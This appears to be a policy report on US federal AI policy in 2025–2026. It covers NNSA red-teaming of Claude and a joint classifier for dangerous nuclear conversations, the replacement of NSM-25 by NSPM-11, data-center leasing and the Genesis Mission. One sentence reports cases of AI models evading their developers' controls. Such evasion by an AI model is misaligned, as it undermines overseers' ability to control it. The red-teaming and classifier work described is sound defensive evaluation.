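The clearest public result was announced on August 21, 2025, seven months into Trump's term (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Anthropic and the NNSA had built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects as harmless or potentially dangerous. It is meant to flag someone looking for help with a weapon, but not a student asking about reactors or a patient asking about radiation treatment.

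According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, then drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from innocent ones. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed examples of dangerous conversations, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect classified information. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some not. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the intended ones, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

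In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is limited evidence that the classifier avoids false alarms. The three percentages together imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

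The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic, flagging some conversations about nuclear weapons that news from the Middle East had prompted. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to recognize these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic did not give error rates for real traffic, so its statement that the classifier works well there is hard to check.

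For the history of the program, the classifier is mainly evidence that people kept working. The pilot was due to end in February 2025, but that summer NNSA and laboratory staff were still collaborating with Anthropic, which wrote that the evaluations of its models were also continuing. NSM-25 did not require a classifier. NNSA staff went beyond measuring a danger and helped to reduce it, under a president who had promised to remove Biden's restrictions on AI.

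Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In a later statement on the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department. This could mean the joint work had ended, or only that the two sides had finished building the classifier and Anthropic was now running it.

### What the NNSA asked Congress to fund

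The NNSA's budget requests are better evidence of the government's intentions. The first from the Trump administration, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), covers fiscal year 2026. One of its priorities is to develop and retain nuclear experts who can carry out "timely evaluations" of frontier AI models. The evaluations would cover the models' nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", the phrase NSM-25 used for the same job. Someone at the NNSA evidently still saw the 2024 instructions as a description of the agency's work.

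The money was for Nuclear Threat Science, a program that studies improvised, stolen and foreign nuclear weapons. According to the request, the program led the NNSA's work on how AI, and language models in particular, changed the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The NNSA wanted funds to "maintain" a repeatable framework for assessing how AI might help an adversary's nuclear efforts, so it had probably built at least part of its testing system by mid-2025. The request does not show whether the agency met the February deadline.

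The fiscal year 2027 request repeats the sentence about evaluating frontier models almost word for word. In *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy also promises to advance the assessment framework and inform decision makers about open and private language models. The request adds some money to study whether AI tools, combined with publicly available computer codes, weaken existing protections for nuclear information. Five national laboratories support the technical work of Nuclear Threat Science.

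The cost of this work is harder to determine. The NNSA requested increases of $90 million for 2026 and $152 million for 2027 for the counterterrorism and counterproliferation program that contains Nuclear Threat Science. But that money also pays for emergency response teams, FBI training, nuclear forensics and new buildings, so the figures don't show whether the AI evaluations employ a dozen people or a hundred.

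Congress also does not have to follow a budget request. It provided $2.367 billion for the whole nonproliferation account in fiscal year 2026, about $80 million more than the administration had sought, so the NNSA had no obvious shortage of money that would have forced it to stop the testing.

The department's website supports the same conclusion. The Department of Energy's undated page *AI* states that the department "leads, via NNSA" the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. This is weaker evidence than the budget, because the wording closely follows the department's October 2024 statement and may have been left online since then.

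The public evidence is much more limited for chemical and biological weapons. The same page mentions coordinating assessments of these threats across the government, but there is no public sign of the roadmap due in May 2025 or the pilot project due that July. The yearly reports to the president were probably too sensitive to publish, so the lack of public copies doesn't show that nobody wrote them.

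### What NSPM-11 put in its place

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says "ideological mandates" slowed the government's adoption of AI. NSPM-11 cites bureaucracy and dependence on a single supplier as problems. These stated reasons had little to do with nuclear tests of AI models.

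The testing discussed in the new memorandum is mostly meant to establish whether the AI systems that soldiers and intelligence officers use are reliable, secure and under their control. The nuclear tests under NSM-25 instead measured whether a model, including one the government never intended to use, could help someone do harm. A perfectly reliable assistant that readily explained weapons design could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

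| Job | NSM-25 (2024) | Public text of NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for nuclear and radiological risk | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | No mention |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | No mention |
| Send the president yearly findings on model risks | Energy and AISI, separately | No equivalent |
| Red-team models with companies | AISI as main contact, with NNSA leading on nuclear risk | An option for the Pentagon, Energy, the NSA and the director of national intelligence |
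| Standardize national security testing methods | No single office | Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |

The word "nuclear" does not appear in the public text. The White House gave the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Energy Department has no assigned role in writing them, although its laboratories have spent decades checking complicated weapons that they cannot detonate in tests.

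Elsewhere, the memorandum requires Energy to work with other agencies "through the Genesis Mission" to develop ways of applying AI to national security. This is an instruction to use AI, and it would be a stretch to read it as an order to test companies' models for dangerous knowledge. The NNSA had already moved toward using AI this way by asking companies how they could help it build and run classified AI for its own work, with replies due in January 2026, according to its announcement.

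Another provision comes closer to the old testing. The Energy Department, the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced American AI. The main concern is theft, including "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. But the partnerships may include joint red-team exercises on any subject. NNSA experts could test a model's nuclear knowledge in these exercises if they and the company wanted to, but they are no longer required to do such testing.

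The phrase "associated guidance" is also narrower than it may sound. It most obviously covers the separate framework, issued with NSM-25, of rules for how national security agencies could use AI. It probably does not cover the agreement between Energy and Commerce, which predates NSM-25 by two months. NSPM-11 also contains the standard clause that preserves whatever authority departments already have by law, and the NNSA had tested Claude for six months without NSM-25.

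Some of NSPM-11 may be secret, since it called for a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, "to address sensitive national security issues". Testing AI models for nuclear risks would fit that description. But NSM-25 also had a classified annex, and it still included the nuclear testing duties in its public text. If Trump's officials moved those duties to the annex, they chose to hide an instruction that Biden had announced, perhaps because they saw no benefit in publicizing it.

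### The problem of Anthropic

A dispute between the government and Anthropic, the NNSA's best-known testing partner, further complicates the testing. In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

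NSPM-11 then required national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Breaking Defense read this as aimed at Anthropic, but noted that the NSA was using one of the company's most advanced models. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". So the NNSA could probably keep testing Claude even if the department had to stop buying it, but an official would have to request an exception and report it to the White House.

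Anthropic's own safety reports offer only weak evidence. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 still grouped radiological and nuclear risks with chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has headings for chemical and biological evaluations but none for nuclear ones. However, the company may have reorganized its reports for reasons unrelated to the NNSA, and it never published the NNSA's results anyway.

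### The cyber tests of June 2026

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new framework for testing frontier models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities, mainly a model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses.

Officials first develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement.

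The order puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security in charge. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, and coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". The order never names the Energy Department or the laboratories, so they can take part only if the lead agencies invite them. The lead agencies might well do so, since the laboratories have supercomputers and cyber specialists, and TRAINS already connects them to Commerce.

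NSM-25 had also given classified cyber tests to the NSA, so this is not really a demotion for Energy. But in 2024 nuclear and cyber tests had parallel instructions, with the same 120-day deadline. By June 2026 the president had ordered a detailed new process for cyber tests and publicly ordered nothing for nuclear ones. A model with dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons but mediocre hacking ability would not meet the order's definition of a covered model.

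Klare reads the two June directives as a turn towards caution after a year and a half of largely hands-off policy. He attributes the turn partly to alarm about Claude Mythos, a model that proved very good at finding flaws in computer code, and partly to cases of AI models evading their developers' controls. His reading seems right for cyberattacks and for AI that the government uses. But the testing language he quotes from NSPM-11 applies to systems that national security agencies adopt, and it does not replace what NSM-25 had required for nuclear risk.

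### Did the nuclear tests stop?

Several facts support the view that the tests ended. Trump removed the only presidential document that specifically required them, published no replacement and assigned other agencies to write test methods. The NNSA's known references to the work all seem to predate June 2026. Its partner company had fallen out with the Pentagon and was describing their joint classifier as a past project.

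This silence is weak evidence that the tests have ended, however, because they were always secret and even Biden's officials published no results. Most of the other evidence suggests that they continue. NNSA staff began the tests before NSM-25 and carried on for months after Biden left office. Trump's appointees twice asked Congress to fund the experts who run them, most recently in April, weeks before NSPM-11 was issued in June. It would be odd to request the money and then abolish the work without mentioning it. The reasons they gave for rescinding NSM-25 concern other parts of that document.

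Some testing of AI models for nuclear risks has therefore probably continued, under the NNSA's general responsibility for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But the obligation to test has clearly gone, unless the classified annex restored it. No public order now requires the NNSA to evaluate a new model within 30 days, requires a yearly report to the president, or directs the department to prepare for chemical and biological tests. If a future energy secretary lost interest, or the NNSA needed its experts elsewhere, the testing could shrink without anyone having to announce it. The easiest sign to check will be whether the NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2028, the first since NSPM-11, keeps the sentence about evaluating frontier models.

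## What did the Trump administration revoke and keep before November 2025?

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. The stated reasons concern diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and none is specific to AI. NSM-25 stayed in force for 16 months after Biden left office.

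FASST had no successor until the Genesis order ten months later. Congress included some money for AI models in the July 2025 budget law, but for most of this time the department had to decide what to do with Biden's AI projects without a new program to guide it.

### What revoking the 2023 order changed

Besides the model testing, scientific models and coordinating office, Biden's order gave DOE some smaller jobs. These included a report on AI and the electric grid and a pilot program with the National Science Foundation to train 500 new researchers by 2025 (Federal Register, 2023). The deadlines ran from February to July 2024, so Trump was mostly revoking instructions that the department had already had time to carry out.

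Revoking the order removed the mandate that Stevens had cited in 2024 and any obligation to continue the work. It did not close the coordinating office or stop the NNSA's tests. A new energy secretary could continue the projects under the department's ordinary powers or let them lapse.

Some of the tasks were politically vulnerable because Biden's staff had listed them under goals that Trump's officials rejected. The scientific models and the coordinating office came under a paragraph about resilience to climate change and an "equitable clean energy economy", although a model that predicts the properties of a new alloy, for example, has little to do with either goal.

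Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, or propose doing so. The advisers also had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

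That standard could have justified almost any decision about DOE. An official could call testing models for nuclear risks a burden on AI companies or a service to national security. The order singled out only two earlier policies for revision, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. It did not require anyone to publish the results of the review, so the department's later behavior is better evidence of what survived. NNSA staff continued testing models, and the coordinating office kept its name until November. A separate review of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in March 2025, left NSM-25 in place.

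### Data centers on the department's land

AI data centers are the clearest case from these months because both presidents issued detailed orders and the Energy Department chose sites. Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), told the Energy Department and the Pentagon each to find at least three sites, if possible, to lease to companies. The companies would build data centers large enough to develop frontier models, and the power supply to run them.

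The departments had to name sites by February 28, invite proposals by March 31 and announce winners by June 30. Construction was supposed to begin by January 1, 2026, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

In return for the land, Biden wanted a good deal from the companies. As far as the law and national security allowed, the leases would require them to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour
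- pay the full costs, including market rent, new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings
- sign an agreement with AISI to help it evaluate the AI models developed or run at the site
- follow security standards that protected the models from theft
- plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms

"Clean" included nuclear and geothermal power as well as wind and solar. A gas plant could qualify only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

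The agreement with AISI would have given the government leverage that NSM-25 lacked, because a company that wanted federal land would have had to cooperate with testing.

Trump left this order in place for six months, so all three early deadlines fell while it was still in force. The department missed the first, but in April 2025 it published a request for information that listed 16 possible sites on its land, well beyond the minimum. It had evaluated thousands of acres, as MeriTalk reported. The department aimed for data centers to begin operating there by the end of 2027, the same year as in Biden's order. DOE staff were probably building on preparations for that order, although the department's leaders presented the plan as Trump's.

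On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order also directed the Energy and Interior departments to offer sites for data centers, so it kept the leasing policy that Biden's order had started. It sped up environmental reviews and dropped Biden's lease conditions. Its list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can supply steady power on demand, but does not name wind or solar.

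The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes Biden's order for containing "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did have climate requirements, but DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) requirements are harder to find in its rules for leasing sites, unless the term covers labor standards and consultation with Native American tribes.

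The next day the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its announcement credited Trump's executive orders. Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant and has no national laboratory. The other three sites have laboratories, but private companies would pay for and run the data centers there too. The department would mainly lease out land rather than give its scientists new computers.

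### What happened at the four sites

GovWin IQ's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges* (2025) reports that the department had invited proposals for all four sites by December 2025. The sites have fared very differently since then.

**Paducah** is the furthest along. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy announced that Brookfield, an investment company, would develop the data center campus and NextEra Energy would build its power supply. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The campus would use 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of new gas generation with up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power supply agreement. The department expects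 construction to finish in 2031.

**Savannah River** had a preferred developer but no lease when the NNSA announced its choice on July 20, 2026. The agency picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation. The power would come first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. The NNSA (2026) stressed that the selection was not a final award.

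Data-center plans at **Oak Ridge** have stalled. By its December 2025 deadline, the department had received proposals for two parcels, one just west of the national laboratory, but it was turning them down for the time being. A department spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*) that it would concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at another former enrichment site in Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth was not among the four sites chosen in 2025. The spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. Two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these do not apply within the city.

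Idaho offered by far the most land, about 44,000 acres. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* gives priority to plans that combine data centers with new energy technologies, such as advanced reactors, enhanced geothermal systems and underground cold storage. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the first applications were due on November 7, 2025, with selections planned by December 19. Companies could still apply after that first due date.

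The Trump administration has therefore kept the basic arrangement in Biden's order, under which companies get federal land if they pay for the data center and its power. Both presidents promised that other electricity customers would not bear the cost. Biden's clean-energy condition no longer applies. Paducah's gas plant would not meet it unless the plant captured nearly all its carbon dioxide, and the department's announcement does not mention carbon capture.

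Dropping the conditions has not produced data centers on Biden's timetable. Paducah's completion date is four years later than his target for full operation. That target was probably unrealistic under any rules, because it allowed less than three years to choose a site, find a developer and build both a data center and its power supply.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Trump's advisers finished their action plan in July, one day after the 180-day deadline. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.

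*America's AI Action Plan* is a list of recommended policies, and it could not supply money for them. It gave the Energy Department a part in several:

- investing in automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, built in collaboration with the national laboratories
- setting up secure computing environments in which researchers can use AI on restricted government data
- developing better ways to evaluate AI, and facilities for trying out AI systems in realistic conditions
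- using the laboratories' AI expertise to train students and teachers
- recruiting leading AI researchers into the department

Much of the plan resembled FASST, but it did not revive FASST's name or propose the large family of government-built models that Stevens had sketched. It was closer to the modest parts of FASST than to the parts that would have needed billions of dollars.

The plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear ones. It put CAISI in charge, working with other agencies that had relevant expertise. The instruction was less specific than the one NSM-25 had given the NNSA, but it shows that a year before Trump rescinded the memorandum, his advisers did not oppose the testing itself.

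The plan mattered most to the laboratories later. CIO Dive reported that the Genesis order cited the plan's call to "invest in AI-enabled science" as part of the case for the new program.

### The laboratories' agreements with AI companies

The laboratories were already working with AI companies before the plan came out. On January 30, 2025, ten days after the inauguration, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models to the national laboratories, which by OpenAI's count employ about 15,000 scientists. OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share. The planned uses included cybersecurity, disease research and nuclear security.

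Ten days is very little time to negotiate such a deal, so the talks almost certainly began under Biden. Los Alamos and OpenAI had already announced a partnership in July 2024 to study how scientists could safely use AI models in biology laboratories.

At the end of February, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. In July, after a smaller pilot, Lawrence Livermore gave its whole staff of about 10,000 access to a version of Claude.

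These agreements are good evidence that the laboratories kept working with AI companies through the change of president. They are weaker evidence that FASST survived, because the laboratories were mostly customers for models that companies had built.

### The new offices of November 2025

On November 20, four days before Trump signed the Genesis order, the Department of Energy announced a major reorganization. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which had run FASST, was no longer on the organization chart, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear* and Latitude Media's *The Department of Energy Is Reorganizing*.

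The Department of Energy had renamed the office. *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025), published by the department, lists it as the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and also lists a separate, new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says the second office leads and coordinates the department's work on advanced supercomputers and AI, which is close to what Biden's 2023 order had asked the old office to do. The old office therefore survived under another name, but the new one took over at least part of its most important function.

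Both offices report to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM executive, as do the Office of Science and the 13 laboratories that Holland & Knight classes as nondefense. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) compares the new organization chart with the one from January 2025, when the under secretary also oversaw nuclear energy, fossil energy, renewables and electricity. Those programs moved elsewhere, which left Gil with a narrower job and more reason to concentrate on AI.

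The reorganization's practical effect is uncertain. A former senior manager at the Office of Science told Adrian Cho of *Science* that the new offices might be a "performative" show of support for the White House's priorities. Others feared that the department would build them by taking money and staff from the Office of Science. In its briefing, the department confirmed such a transfer for fusion research but did not mention one for AI. It also left the details of staff reassignments for later, so the AI office existed mostly on the organization chart when the Genesis Mission began.

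The briefing does not show how many people from the old office remained, either. Wu and Smith (2026), of the Federation of American Scientists, describe a major loss of staff across the department during 2025. If most of the people who planned FASST left, the renamed office would preserve little of the original.

AI still did much better than clean energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability* counted eight offices with important responsibilities that the department had dismantled, while AI gained an office named for it. The NNSA changed very little, so the people who tested AI models for nuclear risk stayed under the same management.

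### What the administration revoked, kept, renamed and reassigned

| Item | Result by late November 2025 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, including DOE's AI tasks | Revoked | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| NSM-25 | Kept | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| NNSA testing of AI models for nuclear risk | Kept | Staff continued after the 2023 order ended |
| FASST | No formal decision | It had no statute or appropriation to cancel, and no successor until Genesis |
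| Executive Order 14141 | Revoked | Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 |
| Leasing DOE land for AI data centers | Kept | DOE chose four sites on July 24, 2025 |
| Clean-power and model-testing conditions for those leases | Revoked | They ended with Executive Order 14141 |
| Laboratory work with AI companies | Kept | Laboratories gave more staff access to commercial models |
| AISI | Renamed | It became CAISI in June 2025 |
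| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Renamed | It became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps |
| Coordination of DOE's AI work | Reassigned | The new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum took the lead |

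## What is the Genesis Mission, and what did it do in its first year?

Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025, four days after the Department of Energy (DOE) announced its new AI office. DOE wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Unlike FASST, Genesis had a presidential order and an official schedule from the start. A year later, DOE had chosen nearly 300 research projects and built at least part of a shared computer system for them, but it had published few scientific results.

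### Who leads it

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), divides leadership between two officials. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, must carry out the mission within his department and build the mission's shared computer system. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other participating agencies. The secretary may also choose a senior political appointee to run the mission day to day. Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

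Wright can tell the national laboratories what to work on, but he has no authority over NASA or the National Institutes of Health. So Kratsios's role became more important as other agencies joined in 2026. NASA describes the mission as led by Kratsios's White House office, while DOE usually describes it as its own, and the order supports either description.

### What the Platform must contain

Most of the order's technical instructions concern the American Science and Security Platform, or "the Platform". It is meant to connect computers, data and laboratory equipment in many places, so that a researcher can use them together without negotiating separately with each laboratory. The energy secretary must provide six kinds of resource, "to the maximum extent practicable":

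| Required part | What researchers would use it for |
|---|---|
| Laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing | Training AI models and running large simulations |
| AI agents and other systems for modeling and analysis | Exploring possible designs, judging results and automating a series of tasks |
| Predictive models, simulations and design tools | Estimating how something will behave before anyone builds it |
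| Foundation models for particular sciences | Starting from a model that already knows the field |
| Government, company, open and computer-generated data | Training models and checking their predictions |
| Automated laboratories and manufacturing equipment | Making and testing what the models suggest |

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps, such as searching the literature, writing code and running a simulation. Agents would make many of the connections between the Platform's other parts.

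Some of the data are classified, and some belong to companies. The order therefore requires DOE to vet outside users, set cybersecurity standards for them and decide who owns inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. Writing these rules may be as difficult as building the software. A company is unlikely to contribute its data if competitors can see them, and the weapons laboratories cannot put classified data where university researchers might gain access to them.

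### One research problem, from the data to the laboratory and back

Recovering rare metals from old magnets shows how the parts are supposed to work together. Suppose researchers have dissolved some magnets and want to separate the samarium, a rare-earth metal, from the cobalt. They can use selective precipitation, which means adding a chemical that turns one metal into a solid while the other stays in the liquid. The result depends on the chemical, its concentration, the acidity and the temperature, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

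With a complete Platform, the work might go like this:

1. The researchers collect data from earlier experiments and add simulated results from a supercomputer.
2. They use the data to adapt a chemistry model, which then predicts how much samarium each set of conditions will recover and how pure it will be.
3. An AI agent chooses a few promising experiments. It may also include some where the model is unsure, because those results would teach it more.
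4. An automated laboratory mixes the solutions, collects the solids and measures them.
5. The measurements go back into the data, including the failures. The model's predictions improve, and the agent chooses the next experiments.

People would still set the goal and the safety limits, and decide whether the final process was cheap enough to use.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing a workflow much like this one. The workflow's AI agents plan precipitation experiments, evaluate the results and look for better conditions, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). The laboratory has recovered samarium from samarium-cobalt magnets, rare earths from neodymium magnets, and high-purity magnesium from produced water, the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. DOE expects the method to shorten the search for a good process from months or years to days.

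This is one of the most concrete results DOE has published under the Genesis name. But the department reports "high yields" without figures, and it does not compare the agents with experienced chemists working on the same problem. Pacific Northwest also built the workflow on its own software, SciLink, so the workflow's success is better evidence for the general method than for the Platform.

The method will suit some fields much better than others. A precipitation experiment is quick and cheap to repeat, but testing how a metal ages inside a reactor can take years, however well an agent plans the test. Gil told staff at Brookhaven in February 2026 that some problems lacked suitable data and others needed more advanced AI. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wanted problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it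 grows and learns from more data.

### Which deadlines did the department meet?

The order set six main deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Time allowed | Date | What was due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List of at least 20 research challenges, for the White House | DOE published 26 on February 12 |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Inventory of available computing, storage and networks | Unclear |
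| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | First data and models for the Platform, and a plan for adding other datasets | Unclear |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review of robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Demonstration of an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge | Partly met, on the public evidence |
| One year | November 24, 2026 | First annual report to the president | Unclear |

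Much is unclear because the order does not require DOE to publish any of this work. For example, DOE had 60 days to send the list to Kratsios, so it could have met that deadline and still published the list 20 days later. In February Gil said his teams were on track to meet the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

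The expanded list of challenges was probably late. Kratsios had 30 days after receiving DOE's list to review it and coordinate an expanded version with other agencies. If DOE submitted its list on time, that period ended around February 22, but the White House did not announce the new challenges until July 22.

The annual report should be the most useful document, because it must cover the Platform's capabilities, its users, the partnerships with companies and any "measurable scientific advances". It goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office, and there is no sign that the administration has released it. On the anniversary, the Department of Energy updated a public fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Its claim that the mission "laid the foundation for a new era of scientific discovery" is much easier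 to defend than a list of discoveries would be.

### The 26 challenges

The challenges are the research problems the mission is supposed to solve. Some are basic science, while others are closer to engineering or office work. The grouping below follows IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 8 | Designing materials, running particle accelerators, predicting water supplies |
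| Lower costs and greater efficiency | 7 | Nuclear power, fusion, the electric grid, nuclear cleanup |
| National security | 6 | Weapons design and production, tracing nuclear materials, critical minerals |
| Manufacturing | 3 | Biotechnology, microelectronics |
| Data centers | 1 | Testing new technologies and connecting them to the grid |
| Historical data | 1 | Digitizing eight decades of nuclear records |

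A few challenges have numerical targets. For the grid, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) sets targets of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by "up to" 10 percent. The second target is nearly impossible to miss, since a 1 percent improvement would meet it. Other challenges have no comparable number. The department expects the accelerator challenge, for instance, to lead to breakthroughs in medicine, materials and energy, but it would be hard to determine in 2030 whether AI-controlled accelerators had produced them.

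### Companies and the consortium

In December 2025 DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer NVIDIA. These record an intention to work together and leave most of the details for later contracts. DOE also announced its first $320 million in awards that month, largely for work at the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

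On February 9, 2026, DOE announced a Genesis Mission Consortium to give outsiders one place to find information, join working groups and look for partners. Members are expected to contribute resources such as computing power, technical expertise or AI tokens (credit for using a company's models). In return, they benefit from DOE's data, experts and facilities.

This was a practical answer to a problem FASST had also faced. Gil said in February that the laboratories had far less computing power than their own staff and universities could use, and that DOE would have to work with companies to get more. The exchange could be good for the government, but its value depends on terms that are mostly not public. IFP warns that the partnerships should help federally funded scientists learn from industry, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry".

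### 278 projects in July, 297 in October

DOE invited applications for Genesis research projects in March. By early June it had received more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil described as a department record, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

The Department of Energy announced 278 winning projects on July 22. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports 342 participating institutions, including 157 companies and 16 of the 17 national laboratories, though the laboratories lead fewer than a third of the projects. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

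Most of the July winners were in Phase I, which is for small teams. Phase II projects are larger and longer, and each must include a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit. On October 8 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 more Phase II projects and six more in Phase I. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new total as 297.

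That is one more than the sum of 278 and 18. DOE may have added a project between the two announcements, or the July list may have changed during negotiations. DOE had only chosen the July winners for negotiations and could still withdraw any selection before issuing the money. Both figures therefore count selected projects rather than teams that had started work.

The October winners include a company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which will build a "digital twin" of its SPARC fusion machine, a detailed computer model that engineers can use to test changes before making them on the real device. Lawrence Berkeley leads a project to design and run particle accelerators with AI, and Fermilab leads one to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

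By October DOE had also started to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. In debates about AI risk, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any person. DOE uses the term much more loosely, for example for software that Brookhaven and the company Infleqtion are developing to keep a quantum sensor tuned. The new name doesn't appear to have changed the research.

### What other laboratories are doing

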